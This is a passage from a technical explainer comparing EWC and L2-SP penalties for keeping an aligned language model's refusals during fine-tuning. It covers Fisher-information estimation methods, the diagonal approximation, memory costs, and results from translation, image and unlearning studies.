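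EWC and L2-SP give different results after tuning only if the new data favors changes both to weights with high Fisher information and to weights with low Fisher information. EWC then does best if the low-Fisher weights are enough to learn most of the task. This may be true of math problems, if a model can learn to solve them mainly through weights that refusals don't depend on. Poisoned data may be closer to the case with only one useful weight, because learning to give harmful answers means changing the refusals themselves. In that case, there is no particular mathematical reason to expect EWC to outperform L2-SP. This is an inference from a two-weight model, and it needs to be tested in experiments on refusals.

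### Why one penalty strength isn't enough

Comparing EWC and L2-SP at the same $\lambda$ is meaningless because the Fisher values have no fixed scale relative to the weight of 1 that L2-SP gives every parameter. Multiplying every Fisher value by 1,000 and dividing $\lambda$ by 1,000 leaves EWC unchanged, but the L2-SP run with the same $\lambda$ would then have a penalty coefficient 1,000 times smaller.

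In the two-weight model, EWC with $\lambda = 1$ has a new-task loss of 0.417 and raises the old loss by 0.083. L2-SP with $c = 1$ has a lower new-task loss, 0.25, but raises the old loss by 1.25. Arguably, $c = 5$ is fairer, since 5 is the average of the two Fisher values. L2-SP then has a new-task loss of 0.69 and raises the old loss by 0.14, so it is worse than the same EWC run on both tasks.

A fair way to compare the two penalties is to train with each at many strengths and plot performance on the old task against performance on the new one. Thompson, Gwinnup and colleagues (2019) did this in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting During Domain Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation*, when adapting general translation models to patents. They noted that earlier papers compared single runs, where one system might be better on the new material and the other on the old. They tried four strengths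 of EWC at each of three learning rates, and did a similar search for a rival method that keeps the model's outputs close to those of the original. EWC had the better curve throughout in five of the six translation directions. In the sixth, Russian to English, the rival did slightly better on patents at settings that caused more forgetting.

Thompson and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on overlap with a human translation. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the English-to-German model's general score from 24.2 to 5.7. The best EWC run that did no worse than ordinary fine-tuning on patents kept it at 16.2. They didn't test a uniform pull, so we can't tell how much of EWC's benefit came from the Fisher information.

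Producing a curve also requires a fair search over the other training settings. In the two-weight model, gradient descent without a penalty moves both weights from 0 to 1 together, so stopping it early produces the same set of solutions as L2-SP. The match is exact only because the two curvatures are equal, but early stopping and a lower learning rate are easy enough to try that any penalty should have to outperform them. Thompson and colleagues found that the learning rate had a large effect on both old and new performance.

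The hyperparameter search can even change the conclusion about a method. In *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning*, Li and colleagues changed only the momentum, a setting that carries part of each training step over into the next. Lowering it from the usual 0.9 to 0 reduced plain weight decay's error on dog photographs from 17.2% to 11.0%. They concluded that weight decay can match penalties that pull toward the starting weights if the search is good enough, though they measured accuracy only on the new task.

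### Image classifiers with and without Fisher weights

When Li, Grandvalet and Davoine proposed L2-SP, they also tested a version with EWC's weighting, which they called L2-SP-Fisher. It differs from standard EWC only by applying ordinary weight decay to the new final layer, which has no counterpart in the original network. They expected the Fisher version to perform better, but on every dataset its accuracy on the new task was the same as L2-SP's or up to 0.4 points lower, and they recommended the simpler L2-SP.

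They also put the original final layer back and tested the networks on the original task:

| New task | Accuracy lost, weight decay | Accuracy lost, L2-SP | Accuracy lost, L2-SP-Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 24.1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Dogs | 14.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| General objects, 30 images per class | 15.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| General objects, 60 images per class | 16.9 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

The Fisher version forgot less than L2-SP every time, but only by 0.4 to 0.6 points, while moving the center of the penalty from zero to the starting weights had reduced forgetting by 9 to 19 points. Even this small difference is hard to interpret, because the Fisher version also learned the new task slightly less well on three of the four tasks, and a slightly stronger L2-SP penalty might have had both effects. Li and colleagues tuned each penalty for accuracy on the new task and reported one setting of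 each, so the results don't show whether the two methods differ in the trade-off they offer between learning and forgetting or were only tested at different points on the same trade-off.

The follow-up paper *A baseline regularization scheme for transfer learning with convolutional neural networks* (Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, 2020) explains why the results were so close by plotting the Fisher values layer by layer. The values were high and uneven in the first layers, but most of those in later layers were within a factor of ten of each other. The Fisher version was therefore much like L2-SP with a stronger penalty on the first layers.

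In the same paper, the difference was much larger on a dataset of food photographs. The original network classified 76.7% of the old images correctly. Fine-tuning on food lowered that accuracy by 64.5 points with L2-SP and 53.2 with the Fisher version, while accuracy on food was 85.4% and 85.1%. Keeping 11 more points of accuracy on the old images is worth losing 0.3 points on food. But the Fisher version still lost more than two thirds of the network's original accuracy, and a stronger L2-SP penalty might have achieved a similar balance, since neither method had been tuned to preserve accuracy on the old images.

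### Translation models

A translation study provides a more direct test because the researchers wanted to preserve the old skill. In *Domain Adaptive Inference for Neural Machine Translation*, Saunders, Stahlberg and colleagues (2019) compared ordinary fine-tuning, a uniform penalty equivalent to L2-SP, and EWC. They tuned the strength of each penalty separately, using validation data from both the old and new domains.

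Their hardest test trained an English-to-German model on news, then on TED talks, and finally on a small set of 11,000 sentences about information technology. The BLEU scores were:

| Training | News | TED talks | IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| News only | 37.8 | 25.3 | 35.3 |
| All three in turn, no penalty | 8.0 | 6.9 | 56.3 |
| All three in turn, uniform penalty | 32.3 | 22.6 | 56.9 |
| All three in turn, EWC | 35.8 | 24.6 | 57.0 |

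The uniform penalty prevented about four fifths of the loss on news, and EWC prevented more than nine tenths. EWC was also at least as good on the new domain, so its better retention didn't come from learning less. This makes the comparison more convincing than most that test a single penalty strength, although the uniform penalty might have come closer to EWC at another strength.

The gap was much smaller in easier cases. After training on TED talks alone, EWC scored only 0.4 points higher on news than the uniform penalty. In a Spanish-to-English model trained on health texts and then on biology, the difference on health was 0.1 points, and ordinary fine-tuning had lost only 5.6 points. When two domains are similar, a uniform penalty can prevent nearly all the forgetting, which leaves little for the Fisher information to improve. The two penalties also give similar results in the two-weight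 model when they are weak, but there the reason is that both are close to ordinary fine-tuning.

*Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation*, a 2021 survey, suggests one reason a penalty works so well in this field. It describes a finding that translation models forget by making words from earlier domains less probable and shrinking the corresponding parameters. Patents or IT manuals may rarely use those words, so holding their parameters in place should do little harm to performance on the new task.

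Translation also fits EWC's derivation better than an aligned chat model does, because the translation model learned its old task by minimizing an ordinary prediction loss and Saunders and colleagues had the data for that task. Their results show that Fisher weighting can improve on a uniform penalty in a language model, but they are weak evidence about how much it would help preserve refusals.

### Fisher weights in a modern language model

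A more recent test isolates the effect of the Fisher values, though it uses them to merge trained updates rather than to penalize changes during training. In *FIRM*, Shah, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied unlearning, which removes selected knowledge from a model. Several participants with private data train LoRA updates that make Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, forget hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Another participant trains an update that preserves general knowledge. A server then merges the updates, using each participant's Fisher information to decide how much its update counts for each weight.

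Shah and colleagues say that their comparison of Fisher values with uniform ones doesn't isolate the effect of the Fisher weighting. FIRM normally keeps only the top 10% of Fisher values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. The uniform version changed every weight, so it also altered where the update applied and how large it was. It cut the merged model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 48.3% to 24.5%, about what guessing would achieve. Keeping all the Fisher values gave the same score of 24.5%.

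They therefore ran a stricter control in which both versions changed the same 10% of weights, and they rescaled the uniform update to the same overall size as the Fisher one. They tested each version at ten strengths. At one strength, both models scored 42.97% on hazardous biology, while the uniform version scored slightly higher on MMLU, at 49.94% against 49.76%, and lost slightly more cybersecurity knowledge. The Fisher version had small advantages at some other strengths, but neither version was better across the whole range. The exact Fisher values therefore added no consistent benefit. The control doesn't test whether Fisher information is useful for choosing which weights to change, because both versions used it for that choice.

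FIRM also has an optional correction that is closer to the comparison between EWC and L2-SP. It protects general knowledge by dividing each weight's merged update by $1+\lambda F$, where $F$ comes from the participant that preserves general knowledge. This is the two-weight formula for EWC, with $h = 1$ and the merged update as $b$. Without the correction, the server can limit damage to general knowledge only by shrinking every weight's update by the same factor, as L2-SP does when every weight has the same curvature.

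Shah and colleagues compared the two approaches at different strengths and looked for pairs of models that had forgotten roughly the same amount. Seven pairs matched to within half a percentage point on both biology and cybersecurity. The Fisher correction scored higher on MMLU in three pairs, by 0.2 to 1.7 points, and lower in the other four, by at most 0.1. All three gains came at the largest update sizes, where there was more damage to prevent. The comparison should have favored the Fisher correction, because its Fisher values came from MMLU questions, the same kind used to measure the result.

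## How is the Fisher information estimated for a large language model?

EWC can only outperform a uniform pull if its importance numbers are roughly right. Computing them takes one pass over a set of prompts, during which the weights don't change:

1. Choose prompts that represent the behavior to preserve, such as harmful requests that the model should refuse.
2. Give a prompt to the aligned checkpoint and obtain an answer, either by sampling one from the model or by taking one from a dataset.
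3. Add up the log probabilities that the model assigns to the answer's tokens. The prompt's own tokens don't count.
4. Backpropagate, which means computing the derivative of this sum with respect to every weight.
5. Square each derivative and add it to a running total for that weight.
6. After the last prompt, divide the totals by the number of prompts.

If the derivatives for one weight on four prompts are 0.3, −0.1, 0 and 0.2, its Fisher estimate is (0.09 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.04)/4 = 0.035.

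Implementations differ mainly in where the answers come from and when the gradients are squared. Van de Ven notes that the original EWC paper left out these details and had no official code. Later papers rarely describe them either, although publicly shared code does the calculation in several ways.

### Four versions of the estimate

Write $s_i(x,y)$ for the derivative of $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ with respect to weight $i$ at the aligned checkpoint, and $n$ for the number of prompts. The exact version weights every possible output by its probability:

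$$F_i^{\text{exact}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\sum_{y} p_{\theta^{*}}(y \mid x)\, s_i(x,y)^2 .$$

This method uses a sample of prompts but computes the average over all possible outputs exactly. That takes only two gradients per image for a two-class image classifier, but a language model with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens has about $10^{102}$ possible 20-token answers, which is too many to sum over. Even a single next token would take 128,256 backward passes if done naively.

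The exact Fisher information has a simple formula only in the output layer. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, uses the fact that each derivative in this layer is the product of an incoming activation $a_j$ and an output error. For token $k$, the error is the token's probability $p_k$, minus one if $k$ is the token that appears. The average squared error is $p_k(1-p_k)$, so the exact Fisher value for one next token is $a_j^2\,p_k(1-p_k)$.

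The second version samples one output $\hat y$ per prompt from the model:

$$F_i^{\text{sampled}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} s_i(x,\hat y)^2, \qquad \hat y \sim p_{\theta^{*}}(\cdot \mid x).$$

Sampling answers from the model gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher, meaning the estimate is correct on average over repeated sampling. This method also requires only prompts, so someone who has downloaded an open model without its alignment data can use a public collection of harmful requests and have the model generate the answers.

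The empirical Fisher uses the answer $y$ that the dataset provides:

$$F_i^{\text{empirical}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)} s_i(x,y)^2 .$$

The empirical Fisher has almost the same formula as the Fisher, but it uses the dataset's answers instead of answers drawn from the model's own probabilities. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, stress that it is therefore not a sampling estimate of the Fisher, despite its name.

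The fourth version averages the gradients of a batch of $b$ examples before squaring. With $K$ batches,

$$F_i^{\text{batch}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl(\frac{1}{b}\sum_{(x,y)\in B_k} s_i(x,y)\Bigr)^2 .$$

The empirical Fisher averages the squares of each example's derivatives, so two examples with derivatives of 1 and −1 contribute an average of 1. If their gradients are combined in a batch before squaring, they cancel and contribute nothing. Van de Ven suspects that this batch version spread because it is convenient, since PyTorch normally returns only the combined gradient of a batch. Two popular continual-learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, compute the Fisher this way, so he thinks most published EWC results probably use it.

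The batch shortcut is much less of a problem when the model samples its own answers. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the shortcut then introduces no bias, provided that the result is multiplied by the batch size $b$. The derivatives of independently sampled answers average to zero, so the products between different examples cancel on average. The shortcut does make the estimate noisier. If the derivatives are roughly normally distributed, squaring them separately for 500 answers gives each Fisher value to within about 6%, while averaging them in ten batches before squaring gives it only to within about 45%.

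### A confident refusal

The difference between the true and empirical Fisher is largest for the answers that the model is most certain of. Suppose that it either refuses or complies with a harmful request, and that a single logit $z$ (a raw score that the model converts to a probability) gives a refusal probability of $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The derivative of the log probability with respect to $z$ is $1-p$ for a refusal and $-p$ for a compliant answer. Averaging the squares over the model's own choices gives the true Fisher:

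$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.99$ this is 0.0099. If the dataset's answer is a refusal, the empirical Fisher is $(1-p)^2 = 0.0001$, which is 99 times smaller. Other probabilities give very different ratios:

| Refusal probability | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 999 |

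The ratio of the true Fisher to the empirical Fisher varies from prompt to prompt, so a larger $\lambda$ can't correct for it as it could for a constant factor of 99. Raising the refusal probability from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the true Fisher about ninefold and the empirical Fisher a hundredfold. EWC with the empirical Fisher therefore gives very little protection to weights that matter only for the model's most confident refusals.

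In the table, the ratio between the two versions of the Fisher information grows as the model fits the refusals better, even though both values shrink toward zero. At a refusal probability of 0.99, they would agree only if one dataset answer in a hundred complied. This contradicts a common argument for the empirical Fisher, that the two versions should agree because a well-trained model's probabilities come close to those of the data. Van de Ven attributes the argument to Chaudhry and colleagues, who also thought the exact calculation required too much computation.

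Kunstner and colleagues make this objection more generally. The empirical Fisher approaches the true Fisher if the model can represent the real distribution of answers and has seen enough data relative to its size. Large networks usually fit their training data almost perfectly, which makes the individual gradients small and the empirical Fisher even smaller. High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the two versions agree. In their logistic-regression examples, the two differed for models with at least 85% accuracy but matched for one with 73%, because only the 73% model's assumptions were true of its data.

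They also reject the argument that the empirical Fisher saves computation, since sampling one output per input takes the same number of backward passes as using the dataset's output. For a language model, however, generating the answer adds some computation. Their experiments test the Fisher for speeding up training, not for EWC. Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, acknowledge the criticism but still consider the empirical Fisher practical for preventing forgetting.

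Sampling can also underestimate the Fisher. When the model refuses with probability 0.99, the rare compliant answers account for 99% of the true Fisher. With 200 such prompts and one answer each, the model has a 13% chance of never complying, in which case the estimate is 0.0001, the same as the empirical Fisher. Sampling several answers per prompt makes this less likely.

The sampling settings also affect the estimate. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, would produce the refusal every time and again give 0.0001. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect because it makes probable outputs even more probable. At a temperature of 0.5, the estimate in this example would average about 0.0002, roughly one-fiftieth of the correct value. The developer therefore has to sample at a temperature of 1 and leave every token available.

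### How much the choice changed EWC's results

Van de Ven compared the versions on two standard image tests. Each divides ten classes into five tasks of two classes, which a network learns one after another. The first test uses handwritten digits and a small network with two hidden layers, and the second uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a reduced version of the ResNet-18 classifier. The network always knows which task an image belongs to. He trained each version at many values of $\lambda$, repeated every experiment with 30 random seeds and reported the accuracy at the best $\lambda$:

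| Fisher estimate | Accuracy, digits (%) | Accuracy, photographs (%) | Training time, photographs (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, all images | 99.12 | 84.91 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 images | 98.93 | 84.57 | 668 |
| Sampled | 99.12 | 83.77 | 817 |
| Empirical | 99.12 | 83.28 | 817 |
| Batches of 128 | 99.11 | 83.38 | 667 |
| No EWC | 85.41 | 69.53 | 627 |

On digits, the choice of Fisher estimate made almost no difference to the best accuracy. On photographs, the exact version was 1.6 points better than the empirical one, a difference van de Ven considers substantial. Each result has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the difference is about 1.6 times its standard error if the runs were independent. The sampled version was half a point better than the empirical one, a difference he calls inconclusive. Every version recovered at least 13.7 points of accuracy, compared with roughly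 15 for the best one, so even a crude estimate was much better than no EWC.

The best $\lambda$ depended far more on the version of the Fisher. On the digits, it was orders of magnitude larger with batches of 128 than with the exact Fisher. Van de Ven therefore advises against using another paper's $\lambda$ with a different estimate, which could make EWC look useless. To save time, he recommends using fewer examples rather than a cruder formula, since the exact formula with 500 images gave nearly the full accuracy and added only 41 seconds to training.

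That last piece of advice doesn't apply literally to a language model. The closest equivalent is to use fewer prompts and sample several answers to each. The experiments are also a weak guide to refusals, because a classifier with two possible outputs doesn't produce answers of different lengths.

### Answers with many tokens

The log probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so its derivative is a sum too. Let $s_{i,t}$ be the contribution of token $t$. Squaring the sum produces products between different tokens, but these average to zero if the model sampled the answer. Given the earlier tokens, the expected derivative at the next one is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. As a result,

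$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_t s_{i,t}\Bigr)^2\Bigr] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\bigl[s_{i,t}^2\bigr].$$

One backward pass per sampled answer is therefore enough, and the true Fisher of the whole answer is the sum of its tokens' contributions. With dataset answers, the products of different tokens' derivatives may not cancel. If ten tokens each have a derivative of 0.1, the square of the sum is 1, but the sum of the squares is 0.1. Two implementations of the empirical Fisher can therefore differ by a factor of ten on the same answer if one squares the answer's total derivative and the other squares each token's derivative before adding.

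Most training code averages the loss over tokens rather than summing it. For an answer of $T$ tokens, averaging divides the derivative by $T$ and its square by $T^2$, so a 100-token answer has a Fisher value 10,000 times smaller than it would with a summed loss.

Averaging also changes which answers count most. If each token contributes equally to the true Fisher, summing the token losses makes a 200-token explanation count 20 times as much as a 10-token refusal, while averaging them makes the refusal count 20 times as much as the explanation. No choice of $\lambda$ can undo this, because averaging changes the relative importance of the weights. Dividing the squared derivative of the summed loss by the token count $T$ is a compromise that gives the two answers equal influence.

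All of these options are valid. The summed version limits changes in the probabilities of whole answers, which is the quantity used in the KL justification for EWC. A developer who mainly wants to preserve short refusals might prefer one of the others, and should know which one the code uses.

### Which prompts to use

The Fisher information measures importance only for the prompts used to estimate it. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) uses Fisher information to choose training data. It makes this dependence explicit by defining the Fisher over a reference distribution that represents the capability the model has to retain, and it estimates the Fisher from samples of that distribution.

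For an aligned chat model, the relevant prompts include harmful, borderline and ordinary requests. Harmful requests identify weights that affect refusals. Borderline requests, such as the question about killing a frozen program, identify weights that affect whether the model refuses when it shouldn't. Ordinary requests cover general helpfulness. If all the prompts are harmful, the penalty discourages the model from starting to refuse harmless questions only where the same weights are involved. The alignment set built by Alssum and colleagues has equal numbers of harmful prompts and harmless but suspicious-looking ones, so it would cover the first two kinds but not everyday requests.

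With summed losses, a mixture of equal numbers of 10-token refusals and 200-token ordinary answers would get 95% of its Fisher from the ordinary answers, again assuming equal contributions per token. The Fisher also depends on how confident the model is. In the two-way example, a borderline prompt with a refusal probability of 0.6 has about 24 times the true Fisher of a harmful prompt with a probability of 0.99.

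A simple way to control the balance is to estimate the Fisher separately for each kind of prompt and then combine the results:

$$F_i = w_{\text{harmful}}F_i^{\text{harmful}} + w_{\text{borderline}}F_i^{\text{borderline}} + w_{\text{ordinary}}F_i^{\text{ordinary}} .$$

The developer can then change the weights $w$ without repeating the backward passes, but has to store three sets of numbers until the mixture is final. The right mixture depends on how much over-refusal is acceptable in return for safety, which EWC's mathematics doesn't determine.

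Published work on language models offers little guidance on which prompts to use. Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, trained a chat model with two billion weights on Lithuanian web text, using EWC to preserve its existing knowledge. They didn't have the original training data, so they computed the empirical Fisher from the general-knowledge test MMLU. When the penalty was strong enough, the model also kept its ability to solve grade-school math problems. However, MMLU contains mathematics questions, so this shows only limited transfer beyond the prompts used in the estimate. Šliogeris and colleagues say that their use of MMLU still needs a theoretical justification, and they didn't measure refusals.

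### Why the useful λ varies so much

Any choice that makes the Fisher values smaller requires a proportionally larger $\lambda$. The following examples use the cases worked out above, with the batch row assuming independent derivatives that average to zero:

| Choice | Change in the Fisher values | Change in λ for the same pull |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical instead of true Fisher, refusal probability 0.99 | 99 times smaller | 99 times larger |
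| Loss averaged over 100 tokens instead of summed | 10,000 times smaller | 10,000 times larger |
| Squared average of 128 gradients instead of individual squares | 128 times smaller | 128 times larger |
| Sum over 10,000 prompts instead of an average | 10,000 times larger | 10,000 times smaller |

The second and third choices together change $\lambda$ by a factor of 1.28 million. Van de Ven's formula for the batch version has a sum inside the square, while the formula above has an average. A sum would make the Fisher values larger and the best $\lambda$ smaller. He found that $\lambda$ had to be larger, which is consistent with averaging, the default in PyTorch.

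The appropriate $\lambda$ also depends on the size of the model. Suppose the squared derivatives for a typical answer add up to 20 over two billion weights. The average Fisher value is then $10^{-8}$, and EWC needs $\lambda = 10^{8}$ for its average coefficient to match that of L2-SP with a strength of 1. A much smaller network with the same total would need a much smaller $\lambda$.

The penalty strengths that Šliogeris and colleagues tested (100, 1,000, $10^6$, $10^9$ and $10^{12}$) are therefore less strange than they look. They report that math ability survived above about $10^6$ and that the model hardly changed above about $10^{11}$, though they tested nothing between $10^9$ and $10^{12}$. Without the Fisher values, we can't tell whether these penalties were stronger or weaker than the one in the Atari experiments, where $\lambda$ was 400.

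Dividing all the Fisher values by their average leaves the relative importance of the weights unchanged and makes $\lambda$ equal the average coefficient on the squared distances, so its scale is comparable to that of L2-SP. The developer still has to tune $\lambda$, but no longer has to search across ten orders of magnitude. The largest Fisher values can still make training unstable.

### Memory and computing time

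For a model with 8 billion weights, a copy of the anchor takes 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, and a diagonal Fisher takes another 32 GB at 32 bits. EWC uses both at every training step, so it adds 48 GB to the memory for ordinary training, while L2-SP adds only the 16 GB for the anchor. For comparison, Adam's two running averages take 64 GB at 32 bits.

Storing the Fisher at 16 bits would save 16 GB, but the smallest positive value in the standard 16-bit format is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. An average Fisher value of $10^{-8}$ would therefore round to zero, and the weight would lose its protection. The bfloat16 format covers nearly the same range as 32-bit numbers but keeps only two or three significant digits, which is probably accurate enough for an importance estimate. The running totals should stay at 32 bits until the sum is complete, because low precision would round away small additions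 to a large total.

LoRA needs far less memory. For an adapter with 20 million weights, a 16-bit anchor takes 40 MB and a 32-bit Fisher takes 80 MB. This saving applies when the penalty acts on the adapter's two factors separately. A penalty on their product, as in EWC-LoRA, uses one Fisher value for each entry of the full weight matrix, so it loses most of the saving on the Fisher. This penalty needs no extra copy of the anchor if the frozen weights are the aligned checkpoint.

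Computing the Fisher takes about as much arithmetic as training on a few hundred or a few thousand examples, according to Li and colleagues in *Fishers for Free?* It can still be slow, because squaring each example's gradient separately usually means processing one example at a time, which wastes much of a GPU's capacity. In one of their experiments, estimating the Fisher for eight fine-tuned versions of T5-Large took a total of 8.1 hours on an older GPU. But a developer needs to do this only once per aligned checkpoint and can reuse the estimate for every customer's fine-tuning job.

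### Reusing Adam's squared gradients

Li and colleagues tested whether the calculation is necessary at all. During training, Adam already keeps a running average of squared gradients for every weight:

$$v_i \leftarrow \beta v_i + (1-\beta)\,\bar g_i^{\,2},$$

where $\bar g_i$ is the average gradient of the current batch and $\beta$ is usually 0.999. At the end of training, $v_i$ can serve as a free estimate of the Fisher. It is essentially the batch version with dataset answers, except that it also includes gradients from earlier weights. At $\beta = 0.999$, the influence of an old gradient falls to about a third after 1,000 steps.

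For EWC they used small image classifiers with at most 2.1 million weights, and again told the networks which task each image belonged to. They multiplied $v_i$ by the number of examples behind the ordinary Fisher estimate, a rule that worked well but for which they had no formal justification. The accuracies were:

| Test | No penalty | Ordinary Fisher | Adam's averages, rescaled | Adam's averages, not rescaled |
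|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two classes per task | 95.93 | 99.59 | 98.59 | 98.85 |
| Digits with shuffled pixels | 78.17 | 94.55 | 94.47 | 92.05 |
| Photographs, ten classes per task | 61.82 | 75.96 | 75.30 | 61.53 |

With EWC, Adam's averages performed slightly worse than the ordinary Fisher on all three tests in these results, although Li and colleagues write that they performed slightly better. The difference was at most one point, which is small compared with the benefit of the penalty. Without rescaling, the penalty had no benefit on photographs because the same $\lambda$ was far too weak. In a harder version of the shuffled-digit test, where the network also had to identify which task an image came from, Adam's averages gave 29.64%, compared with 48.25% for the ordinary Fisher and 46.73% for no penalty.

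The experiments don't compare either estimate with L2-SP. One passage describes the baseline as a penalty with equal importance for every weight, which would be L2-SP, but according to the description of the setup, the baseline had no penalty.

Adam's running averages of squared gradients are most convenient for a company that aligned the model itself and saved the optimizer state. Developers who release open models rarely publish that state, so others would have to compute the Fisher anyway. The averages also depend on the loss used in the last stage of alignment, so after direct preference optimization or reinforcement learning they don't contain the derivatives the Fisher requires. Even after supervised training on refusals, they have the same weakness as the empirical Fisher, because a model that has learned to refuse confidently produces very small gradients on those examples.

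## What does the diagonal approximation leave out?

Even with a perfect estimate of every diagonal Fisher value, EWC calculates the penalty for moving each weight as if all the other weights had stayed still, then adds up the penalties. But the effects of changing two weights can reinforce each other or cancel out. The off-diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix indicate which will happen, and EWC discards them.

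The diagonal approximation leaves out the off-diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix because there are too many to store. At four bytes per entry, the full matrix for a model with seven billion weights would take about 200 million terabytes, or half that if symmetric entries were stored only once. Even the block for a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix would take about 1,100 terabytes before that halving.

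Finding the cost of one particular change is much easier. If $s$ is the gradient of an answer's log probability, then $F$ is the average of $ss^{\top}$, and

$$\delta^{\top}F\,\delta = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(s\cdot\delta)^2\bigr].$$

The developer can avoid forming the matrix by computing the slope of each answer's log probability in the direction $\delta$, squaring it and averaging over the answers. But $\delta$ changes at every training step, so the developer would have to go back to the alignment prompts each time, and replay would be simpler.

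### Two weights that act together

Suppose that two weights have this Fisher matrix on the old task:

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This can happen when both weights feed the same unit and their inputs usually rise and fall together. Raising both weights changes the unit's output a lot, while raising one and lowering the other changes it very little. The predicted rise in the old loss is $\tfrac12(\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + 1.8\,\delta_1\delta_2)$, and the diagonal version leaves out the last term:

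| Change to the two weights | Rise in old loss, full Fisher | Rise in old loss, diagonal Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 and +0.5 | 0.475 | 0.25 |
| +0.5 and −0.5 | 0.025 | 0.25 |

The first change does 19 times as much damage as the second, but EWC penalizes them equally. Both diagonal entries are 1, so EWC is identical to L2-SP here, and neither method can penalize the two changes differently at any value of $\lambda$.

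A penalty with the full Fisher can also move one weight to offset the damage from moving another, which a diagonal penalty can't do. Suppose the new task's loss is $\tfrac12(\delta_1-1)^2 + \tfrac12\delta_2^2$, which favors moving only the first weight. With $\lambda = 1$, the full penalty moves the first weight to 0.63 and the second to −0.28. Moving the second weight makes the new task slightly worse but cancels much of the damage from moving the first, so the old loss rises by 0.077. Diagonal EWC never moves the second weight, and at the same new-task loss it raises the old loss by 0.142.

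The error can be much larger with more weights, even if each correlation is tiny. Take 1,000 weights with a Fisher value of 1 each and an off-diagonal entry of 0.01 for every pair. If they all move by 0.01 in the same direction, the diagonal predicts a rise of 0.05 and the full Fisher predicts 0.55. In the worst case, the diagonal underestimates the damage by a factor equal to the number of weights. If each weight instead moves up or down at random, the off-diagonal terms cancel on average, so the diagonal predicts the average rise correctly. The error therefore depends on whether fine-tuning moves correlated weights together.

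### How good is the diagonal in practice?

In *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026) measured the approximation directly, using a network small enough to compute its full Fisher matrix. The network had two hidden layers of 64 units and learned to recognize handwritten digits in two stages, with different digits in each. With standard 28 by 28 images, such a network has about 55,000 weights, and its Fisher matrix has about three billion entries.

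They treated each matrix as a list of numbers and computed the cosine of the angle between the lists, which is 1 when the matrices are identical up to scale. The diagonal Fisher scored about 0.09 against the full Fisher, and the identity matrix, which corresponds to L2-SP, scored about 0.01. Squaring the diagonal's score shows that the diagonal entries account for less than 1% of the sum of the full matrix's squared entries.

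The identity's score also shows how concentrated the Fisher was. Squaring the score and multiplying by the number of weights gives an effective number of sensitive directions. With 55,000 weights, this is about five, or at most a dozen or so given the rounding. The old task was apparently very sensitive to changes in a few directions, each involving many weights, and a diagonal with one number per weight is a poor approximation of a Fisher matrix like that.

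The researchers also trained the network with each version, with every run set up to reach 90% accuracy on the second set of digits after the same number of steps. Loss on the first set rose most with plain training, less with EWC, and less still with a full Fisher penalty. They did not test L2-SP. Even the full Fisher penalty failed a harder test, in which the network had to choose among all the digits, old and new. The loss on that test fell at first and then rose. A better Fisher matrix doesn't fix this because, as De Haan and colleagues explain, each new example lowers the probabilities of the old digits by an amount that depends on the example, whereas the penalty depends only on the weights.

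A result for a much larger model looks far more favorable to the diagonal approximation. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, 2026) reports an $R^2$ of 0.887 for the diagonal against the full Fisher, in experiments with LLaMA-3-8B on 30 tasks. $R^2$ measures how well one set of numbers predicts another, and 1 is perfect. The paper also reports an $R^2$ of 0.991 for predicted against actual loss of alignment, where the prediction is $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}F\delta$ with $F$ computed on alignment data.

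Their abstract doesn't describe how they obtained a full Fisher matrix for a model with eight billion weights. They can't have stored the matrix, but they could have computed its predictions from slopes, as described above, or restricted it to some of the weights. In that second case, "full" would mean something narrower than it does for the digit network.

The two results don't necessarily conflict, because they probably measure different things. The cosine compares every entry of the two matrices. If the 0.887 is a comparison of predicted damage, like the 0.991, it depends only on the updates that were tried, and those updates may not have moved many related weights together.

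A high $R^2$ can also come from differences in the size of the updates. In the two-weight example, suppose every update moves both weights by the same amount, but some updates are larger than others. The diagonal then always predicts 53% of the true damage, which is a serious underestimate, but its predictions are perfectly correlated with the true damage. L2-SP's predictions would be too, so the 0.887 is weak evidence of the Fisher's value without the same figure for a uniform penalty. Updates trained under a penalty are also a harder test than ordinary ones, because training can favor damaging changes that the penalty leaves out.

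### Kronecker-factored blocks

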